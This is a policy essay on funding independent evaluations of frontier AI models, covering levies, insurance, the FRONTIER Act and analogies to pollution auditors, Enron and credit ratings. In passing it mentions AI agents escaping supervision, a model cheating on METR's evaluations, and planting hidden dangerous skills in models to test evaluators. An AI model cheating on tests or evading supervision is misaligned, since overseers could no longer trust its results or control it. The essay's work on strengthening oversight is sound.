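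Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of their clinical trial results. A company that expects a harsh review can't go to another agency. This arrangement is closer to what Kalkar and colleagues want, but the FDA mostly judges evidence that companies have produced at their own expense. The equivalent for AI would be a government institute that checks developers' own tests and charges them for it. A drug company also gets something valuable for its fee, because it can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval. An AI developer generally doesn't need permission to release a model, so it would be paying for scrutiny it could otherwise avoid.

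Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a bank or other regulated firm to undergo a review by an independent expert, known as a skilled person. The firm always pays, but either the firm or the FCA may appoint the reviewer. When the FCA does, the firm pays for an evaluator it didn't choose, which achieves the aim of a pooled fund without needing one. The method suits investigations after something has gone wrong better than routine testing of every new model. Kalkar and colleagues adapt it by letting the fund administrator appoint a panel of other IVOs, paid from the reserve, to re-examine a disputed finding.

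They also describe two funds that depend on the goodwill of the companies that pay. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove posts, through a trust it can't revoke. The trust received $130 million for the first six years, or about $22 million a year. Separate trustees have to consent before a board member's contract can end early. This arrangement protects the money Meta has already paid, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the American government and the world's car makers. One of its committees oversees the research and another reviews it, independently of the sponsors and of each other.

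### A levy of a tenth of one per cent

Suppose a fund needs $100 million a year, the amount that the House bill on CAISI would give the American testing institute. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $105 billion a year. The charge would be

$100 million ÷ $105 billion = 0.095%

or about a tenth of one per cent. If the companies passed all of it on to their customers, a $20 monthly subscription would cost two cents more.

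At its third-quarter pace of about $68 billion in revenue a year, Anthropic would owe the fund about $65 million. OpenAI's revenue is unconfirmed, but if Epoch AI's total is right, it is about $37 billion a year and OpenAI would owe about $35 million. If its revenue is only $30 billion, OpenAI would owe about $29 million and the fund would be nearly $7 million short. A law creating the levy would have to require audited revenue figures from private companies as well as public ones.

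The money would cover a lot of testing. Testing 30 models with the newer benchmarks would cost $14.5 million, and 100 evaluators at $300,000 each would cost another $30 million. That would leave over $55 million for other tests, the reserve, grants and administration. Finding 100 evaluators would be harder than paying them, since METR had only a little over a third that many staff in August.

If developers paid a fixed percentage of their revenue, the fund's income would be very unstable. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so a charge of 0.095% would have raised about $4 million from it that year. At the company's latest revenue pace, the same charge would raise 15 times as much, and evaluators could not expand competent testing that quickly. In a slump, the income could fall just as fast, while the models would still need testing.

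It would be better to set the fund's budget first and then divide it among the developers. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve both the budget and the fees. If the budget were $100 million and OpenAI's revenue were estimated at $30 billion instead of $37 billion, OpenAI would owe about $31 million and Anthropic about $69 million. The error would change how much each developer pays, but the fund would still receive $100 million.

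### Revenue, computing or releases

Revenue is a reasonable measure of what a developer can afford, but a poor measure of the risk it creates or the testing it needs. The table below divides the same $100 million among three invented developers by revenue, by training compute and by number of releases. Large earns $60 billion a year, Busy earns $38 billion and Newcomer earns $2 billion.

| Developer | Share of training compute | Releases | Charge by revenue | Charge by compute | Charge by releases |
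|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40% | 4 | $60 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| Busy | 50% | 10 | $38 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Newcomer | 10% | 6 | $2 million | $10 million | $30 million |

A charge per release follows the cost of testing most closely, but it falls much more heavily on Newcomer, which would pay 1.5% of its revenue, than on Large, which would pay 0.03%. It also gives developers a reason to combine several updates into one release, or to keep a model for internal use, where its agents could still escape supervision. Kalkar and colleagues would reduce the first problem by basing the charge on the complexity of the work and applying it to major changes as well as new models.

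Training compute is a better sign that a developer is building something powerful, and a levy based on it would cover a company that trains large models before it has customers. But *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against relying on one measure of compute. Early rules counted mainly the computing used in the first stage of training, but developers now greatly improve models through later training and by letting them reason for longer. A levy that counted only the first stage would undercharge for some of the most capable models. Outsiders also can't easily check how much computing a developer used.

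Capital spending, the measure that Koivula and Tlaie propose, has a different weakness. A company that owns its data centres has a lot of capital spending, while one that rents computers from a cloud provider may have very little. The levy could therefore charge the cloud provider for models that its customers train. Capital spending has also grown enormously. A 0.05% levy on everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026 would raise about $360 million, but only some of that investment is for developing general-purpose AI.

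The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill already before Congress, has a more suitable measure. It uses "AI-related development expenditures" to decide which developers its rules cover. These include spending on development, training, later modification, security and evaluation, whether a company buys its equipment or pays for it as a running cost. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends at least $11.8 billion a year on computing for its own work. A levy would need a rate of about 0.55% to raise $65 million from that. One drawback is that the developer would pay slightly more if it did more of its own safety testing, but such a low rate would hardly discourage testing.

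### Insurers as payers

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. As Koivula and Tlaie recount, more than 20 business owners then set up an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection organisations that now check cars and medical devices. Because the association had to pay when insured boilers exploded, it had good reason to want strict inspections.

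An AI insurer could hire an evaluator before setting a developer's premium. The developer would still bear the cost through the premium, but the evaluator would work for the insurer. Suppose a policy pays $500 million if a model causes a certain kind of accident. If a lenient evaluator puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1% when it is really 3%, the insurer will expect average payouts of $5 million a year when the true average is $15 million. A developer might look for the cheapest insurer, but an insurer that sets low premiums because it relies on lenient tests will lose money. A lenient auditor hired by the developer faces no comparable loss.

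An insurer has less incentive to support testing when an accident could do far more damage than its policy covers. If an accident would cost $10 billion, a test that lowers its chance by one percentage point is worth $100 million to society but only $5 million to an insurer whose losses stop at $500 million. Insurers also lack a long record of AI accidents from which to calculate the risk, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims worldwide at once.

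Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurance will work only if the law makes clear who is liable. Without liability, a developer has little reason to buy insurance. Insurers may also prefer not to offer it. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier developers that want government contracts to carry explicit cover. Two of its contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company and may have an interest in that market. Insurers could pay for many tests of ordinary business risks, such as faulty code, but they are less suitable as the main source of money for tests of catastrophic risks.

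### Licences without a fund

None of the main American measures creates a pooled fund. The FRONTIER Act would require each "very large" developer to hire its own licensed IVO to assess how well it manages catastrophic risks. The bill defines such a developer as one that in the previous three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time.

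"Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety rules. They could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs has no such rule on payment. Instead, the bill would require a new Commerce Department official to address conflicts of interest by making rules on IVOs' funding and their independence from the AI industry. The government would charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

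The bill also tries to deter leniency through licensing. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if catastrophic risks from models it had verified turned out not to be controlled well enough, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. Fathom, which first proposed IVOs and, according to CNBC, helped draft the bill, prefers this system of competing verifiers with revocable licences.

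We can use the earlier numbers to estimate roughly when the threat of losing its licence would deter an IVO from hiding a problem. Suppose an IVO earns $2 million a year from each of five developers and expects to keep working for ten years. Its licence is then worth $100 million in fees. If reporting a problem costs it $6 million in expected business, hiding the problem is still worthwhile unless the chance of losing the licence is above 6%. The government could raise that chance by ordering extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, which the bill allows. But the bill also protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the threat of losing the licence.

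Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a vote on a combined bill was possible in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

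State levies might depend on what happens to the federal bill. The July version would stop states from placing new duties on developers in areas that include auditing and independent verification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That could rule out a Californian fund. On 19 November Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, outlined a version that would let states go further than the federal rules, but she hadn't published its text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, who will join the Democratic leadership in the House, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing.

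California's two measures became law in September. Under SB 813, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, organisations can apply to a state agency for designation as IVOs by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. They need the designation by 2028, but no developer has to use one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues list no levy or payment rule in either law. Connecticut has a voluntary scheme with up to five IVOs. Developers have a reason to pay for it, because a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

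### Keeping the fund independent

Instead of trying to control the evaluators, developers could try to control the fund. In the levy example, Anthropic would provide about 65% of the money, and a voluntary fund could hardly ignore a member that paid so much. A compulsory levy removes the threat to stop paying, but the companies could still lobby for a smaller budget or a friendlier administrator. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal carries a greater risk of this kind because an industry body would convene the founding members. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude companies from the fund's governance and let them give only technical advice on what an evaluation should cover.

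Evaluators might want to influence the fund too, since they would earn more if it paid for more testing. Kalkar and colleagues would give applicants no vote on awards and have independent auditors check the fund's accounts every year.

The harder problem is that a national fund could become the only important buyer of evaluations. An evaluator that upsets the fund may then have no other source of work, whereas now it can turn to another developer if it upsets one. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the fund's administrator would also be part of the body that grants licences, although it would be governed separately. A government that disliked an evaluator might therefore threaten both the evaluator's income and its right to work by putting pressure on one institution. It would help to publish reasons for every assignment, allow appeals, and keep other sources of money, because an evaluator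 funded by donations, as METR is, can publish findings that the fund would not want to pay for.

### Speed, small developers and foreign models

A committee that invites bids for every evaluation could be too slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If choosing an evaluator took four weeks and the evaluation took the 20 business days that many evaluators want, the report would arrive at about the same time as the next model.

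The fund could avoid most of this delay by assigning each developer an evaluator in advance, for a year or more. When a new model was ready, the evaluator would already have a contract, have passed security checks and have some knowledge of the company. The FRONTIER Act uses continuing assessments of this kind, though the developer would choose the IVO. Creating the fund would still take time. Even the bill's simpler licensing system allows 180 days for writing rules and up to a year after the first licence before very large developers need an IVO. Most of the bodies in Kalkar and colleagues' plan don't exist yet, so a voluntary pool is the most anyone could set up for the next few models.

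The levy needn't burden small developers if it is based on revenue. A company that just met the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold would earn about $17 million a year and owe about $17,000 at a rate of 0.1%. A flat charge of $5 million per release, as in the table of invented developers, would take 30% of its revenue. The evaluation is a greater risk to small companies than a revenue-based levy. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a start-up without the staff for an audit might not launch its product. It suggests that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt developers whose models pose little danger.

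A revenue threshold can also exempt a dangerous developer. The bill counts a developer as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds. A company that has spent $5 billion on training but sells nothing would fall outside the rules for large developers, and a revenue levy would collect nothing from it. A law could close this gap by charging any developer that meets either threshold.

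Foreign developers are harder to charge. A government can tax sales to its own residents, but companies such as DeepSeek give some of their models away. A 0.095% levy on all the revenue of the six leading Chinese AI companies would raise only about $10 million, because they earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic. American developers could complain that they were paying to test their competitors' models, but the cost would be too small to put them at a serious disadvantage. The fund also wouldn't need a foreign developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download.

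## Whether the source of the money changes the findings

The disagreement over who should pay depends largely on whether evaluators go easier on a developer that hires and pays them. Nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment on AI evaluators, and the best evidence comes from pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollution and sends its report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can close a plant or cut off its electricity and water.

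Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can ban firms that file false reports. Despite these rules, a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), which was too little to pay for the measurements. The regulator didn't trust the reports and barely looked at them.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, they changed several parts of the audit for about half of the plants, chosen at random.

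| | Usual system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeat a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

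Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the usual system to repeat the auditors' measurements. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Under the new system, the share was 23 percentage points lower, or about 6%. Many of the false readings under the usual system were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and drew little attention.

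Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for them.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was more truthful when the plant hadn't hired it, so the improvement didn't come simply from the new system attracting more honest firms.

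### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from changing who paid, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment, checks and, later, bonuses. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed other groups of plants that got only some of the changes.

Duflo and colleagues think the changes work best together. If a central pool paid auditors but nobody checked their readings, a plant could still bribe them. An auditor known for leniency would still win business if plants chose their own auditors, even with engineers checking the readings. And if the fixed fee were too low, even an honest auditor couldn't afford to take the measurements.

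The higher fee alone is an unlikely explanation. It raised an auditor's income by about 21,000 rupees per plant, but the researchers estimate that travelling to the plant and taking real measurements cost about 26,000 rupees more than making the numbers up. On average, an auditor who switched to honest work would have been about 5,000 rupees worse off per plant, so the threat of checks, the random assignment or both must have mattered. There is also some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that the accuracy bonus in the second year helped.

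The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the plants in the new system didn't pay for their audits. The experiment tested what happens when a plant can no longer choose or pay its auditor, but not whether plants would accept a levy. An auditor's incentives should be much the same wherever the pool's money comes from.

Fixed terms may not be enough to protect evaluators. Gujarat already had a three-year limit on auditing the same plant, and auditors lied anyway. A firm that had to leave one plant could use its reputation for leniency to find another. The same could happen if AI evaluators had non-renewable contracts but still had to win their next client.

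### From smokestacks to AI models

An AI evaluator's work is harder to check than a pollution auditor's. In Gujarat, engineers could remeasure the same pollutant at the same spot, typically ten days later, and compare the result with a legal limit. AI evaluation has no such limit and no agreed way to measure. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to over 270 depending on how METR treated cheating. If a second evaluator got a different answer, the cause might be leniency, a different scaffold or chance. Without a known correct answer, it would be hard to calculate a bonus for accuracy.

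The lack of a standard also makes it easier for an evaluator to please a client without lying, because the evaluator can choose the more flattering of two defensible methods. In Gujarat, by contrast, an auditor who wanted to help a polluting plant had to invent a number.

The small number of frontier developers probably makes the pressure worse. An audit firm in Gujarat that lost one plant as a client could look for work at hundreds of others, whereas an AI evaluator that loses one developer may have lost a fifth of its possible clients. Assigning evaluators at random would also be hard, because only a few have the skills for a given test.

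But the problem may be less severe in AI than it was in Gujarat for other reasons. Hardly anyone read the pollution reports, and the audit firms competed mainly on price. Journalists, rival researchers and governments read reports on frontier models closely, so a careless evaluator risks public embarrassment. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The experiment is good evidence that a badly designed market can corrupt auditors and that a better design can largely fix the problem, but we can infer little about AI from the size of the effect, 29% against 6%.

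The fall in emissions is the result least likely to carry over to AI evaluations. Plants cut their emissions because the regulator could punish them, and a more honest report on an AI model would change much less if nobody had the power to act on it.

### Enron's accountants

The most famous failure of a client-paid auditor is Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. A few weeks earlier, Enron had cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million. In 2000, it had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting.

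The $52 million was just over half a per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. Andersen could easily have survived losing Enron, but the partners on the account depended on it much more. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Andersen also removed Carl Bass, an in-house specialist who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from his role in overseeing the audit after Enron complained about him.

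The case weakens the argument that Accenture is too big for Anthropic to influence. A client's influence depends on whether losing its business would hurt the people who write the report and the managers who decide their careers. Bass's removal also shows that a client can influence an audit without changing the fee, by getting a particular person removed. OpenAI has a similar opportunity because it has the right to approve the staff that some of its assessors send, although nobody has shown that it has used that right to keep out a critic.

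One scandal doesn't show how often fees distort audits, and larger studies have sometimes found no effect. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined American companies in financial trouble. An auditor who seriously doubts that a company will survive the coming year has to warn investors, which the company usually doesn't want. If consulting fees made auditors lenient, those who earned more from consulting for a company should have issued fewer warnings. The study found no significant link and suggested that auditors cared more about lawsuits and their reputations than about the fees.

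This is reassuring about large fees, but less so about client payment in general. Clients chose and paid all the auditors in the study, so it can't show what auditors would have done if somebody else had paid them. Auditors also have detailed rules to follow, and investors can sue them for ignoring those rules. AI evaluators have few such rules and little risk of lawsuits to deter them from leniency.

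### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They provide a cleaner test of whether the source of payment affects the findings, because the main agencies changed who paid them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue corporate bonds, and S&P followed in 1974.

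Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to be lenient, because the expected fee was high or the bond was of lower quality. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general change in the economy probably doesn't explain the rise.

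Issuers' payments to rating agencies came under much more scrutiny after the 2008 financial crisis. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had also misjudged house prices, so this figure alone doesn't show that fees bought good ratings.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to showing this. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans or bonds sold to investors in slices. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that assigned them, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and an agency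 paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Other evidence shows less bias. Covitz and Harrison (2003), two Federal Reserve economists, tested whether rating agencies delayed downgrades of corporate bonds to please the issuers. They found little sign of this and concluded that the agencies cared more about their reputations than about pleasing issuers.

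Reputation probably does more to keep rating agencies honest about ordinary corporate bonds than about mortgage securities. Corporate bonds have many issuers, and their long record of defaults lets investors see which agency was right. The mortgage securities were new and complicated, and a few banks brought the agencies much of that business. Frontier AI models are more like the mortgage securities, because there are few developers, there is hardly any record of accidents, and the models change every few months.

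The reforms that followed were modest. In 2008, according to Duflo and colleagues, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to be paid upfront. This protects only the fee for the current job, as does OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results.

### Drug-application fees

Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, but they can't choose who examines their drugs. Congress's investigative agency, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed the results in 2002. The typical time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. For safety reasons, companies withdrew about 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. Each period had only a handful of withdrawals, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

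The fees came with deadlines, which may have done more harm than the money. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the analysis is right, an industry can pay for its own scrutiny without getting more lenient reviews, but still make the reviews worse by attaching deadlines to the money. The law creating an AI levy should therefore let the fund or its evaluators set the schedule.

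The FDA's staff are also civil servants with secure jobs, and companies can't sell a new drug without their approval. An AI evaluator in a small nonprofit has neither advantage. The drug fees suggest that a compulsory levy can work, but they are weak evidence about contracts in which developers choose their evaluators.

### When access takes the place of a fee

METR takes no fee from developers, but it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. Some critics therefore think control over access and publication matters more than payment. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have "very privileged access" and know that "it comes at a cost".

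Evaluators with limited access can miss problems even when nobody pressures them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that too little access, information and time make external evaluations less rigorous. They also point out that a European code of practice requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

In October 2026, Anthropic described how it would give outside evaluators different levels of access. CNA reports three tiers.

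| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Its findings without approval, after any redactions | None |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. That is sensible if trust takes time to build, but it also gives SecureBio a reason unrelated to fees to avoid offending Anthropic.

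The six METR researchers at Anthropic have desks and company laptops. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The article compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors permanently inside large banks. Unlike those inspectors, whom a bank can't ask to leave, the METR researchers are there by invitation.

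Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can redact narrow categories of information from them. METR can describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. NDTV reports in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that METR has promised to describe the limits of its scope and access in its report.

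Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions, except that it receives free tokens. It still depends on Anthropic operationally for everything it sees inside the company.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Evaluators had to negotiate for these rights. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks. Both companies had publicly promised evaluators editorial freedom in September. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by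 8 October. Anthropic announced METR's terms a week later.

The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule is reasonable for security, but in such a small field it would tie each evaluator's staff more closely to one developer and leave them with fewer places to go after a dispute.

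Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo has a broader right in its work at OpenAI and can publicly explain the conditions and limitations it worked under.

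METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in provides the clearest evidence that access affects unpaid evaluators. OpenAI gave the two groups a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The Indian Express reports that the groups changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

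Even an evaluator with no fee to lose thought about whether it would be invited back while it was writing its report. This is only one case, described by the evaluators themselves. No outsider has compared the drafts, so we can't tell whether the changes were trivial or made the report noticeably more favorable.

### An unwelcome report with missing evidence

In November 2026, METR showed that it could still publish findings a developer might not like. It had spent about 11 weeks using internal data and employee interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The report came out shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale, while the company's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

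METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

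However, readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

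Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the risks. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said the project was separate from the new embedded-evaluator programme, so it isn't a test of METR's third-tier rights.

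These reports are evidence against the strongest version of the claim about access. Anthropic controlled what METR saw and could remove confidential evidence, but METR still publicly contradicted Anthropic. METR's independent funding may have made that easier, but we don't know what a paid evaluator with the same data would have written. Control over publication did clearly limit how much anyone else could verify.

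### Telling money and access apart

The Gujarat experiment shows that a company can influence an evaluator without controlling access or publication. The law required plants to let auditors in, and the auditors sent their reports to the regulator in a fixed format. Many auditors still lied when the plant chose and paid them. METR and Redwood's admission suggests that access can create pressure without any fee. In both cases, the organisation under examination could withhold something the examiner wanted. Researchers have measured the effects of payment in other industries, while the evidence on access is mostly testimony. The evidence on payment is therefore much stronger, but it doesn't show that payment matters more than access in AI.

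An experiment could compare funding sources. Researchers could train several models to each have a dangerous skill that is hard to find, then randomly assign evaluators to four groups and ask them to test the models. Because the researchers would know which skills they had hidden, they could count how many each report disclosed.

| | Developer can edit the report | Developer can't edit the report |
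|---|---|---|
| **Developer chooses and pays** | Both influences | Payment only |
| **A fund chooses and pays** | Publication control only | Neither |

Suppose evaluators disclose 90% of the hidden problems without one of these influences and 70% with it. If each report covers one problem, researchers would need about 60 reports with the influence and 60 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same 120 reports could test both influences if they were split into four groups of 30. At the earlier estimate of $112,000 per model, they would cost about $13.4 million. Smaller models and simpler tests would be much cheaper. Researchers can't wait for enough real cases, because 120 evaluations would take 28 years at METR's rate of 15 in three and a half years.

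Such an experiment would still miss some of the pressure in real contracts. Evaluators who know that researchers are watching may be unusually careful, and a developer invented for the experiment can't threaten to withhold years of future work. The experiment also wouldn't test the effect of access unless the researchers varied how much information evaluators received.

Evaluators could collect more realistic evidence at little cost by giving a trusted third party a copy of each report before the developer sees it. Researchers could later compare that copy with the published version to measure what the developer's review had changed. The comparison wouldn't reveal anything an evaluator had left out of the first draft to protect its access. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the developer, could catch some of those omissions by repeating the tests.

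Researchers could also study Anthropic's two embedded evaluators, since Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR. Simply comparing their reports would be misleading, because they have different skills and Accenture has other business with Anthropic. A better test would be possible if Anthropic later moved Accenture's fee to a pooled fund, as it says it wants to do in the long run, and left Accenture's access and publication rights unchanged. Researchers could then check whether Accenture's reports became more critical relative to METR's, much as Jiang and his colleagues compared S&P with Moody's. They would need enough reports from before the change, so Anthropic and Accenture would have to start publishing them while Anthropic still pays Accenture directly.
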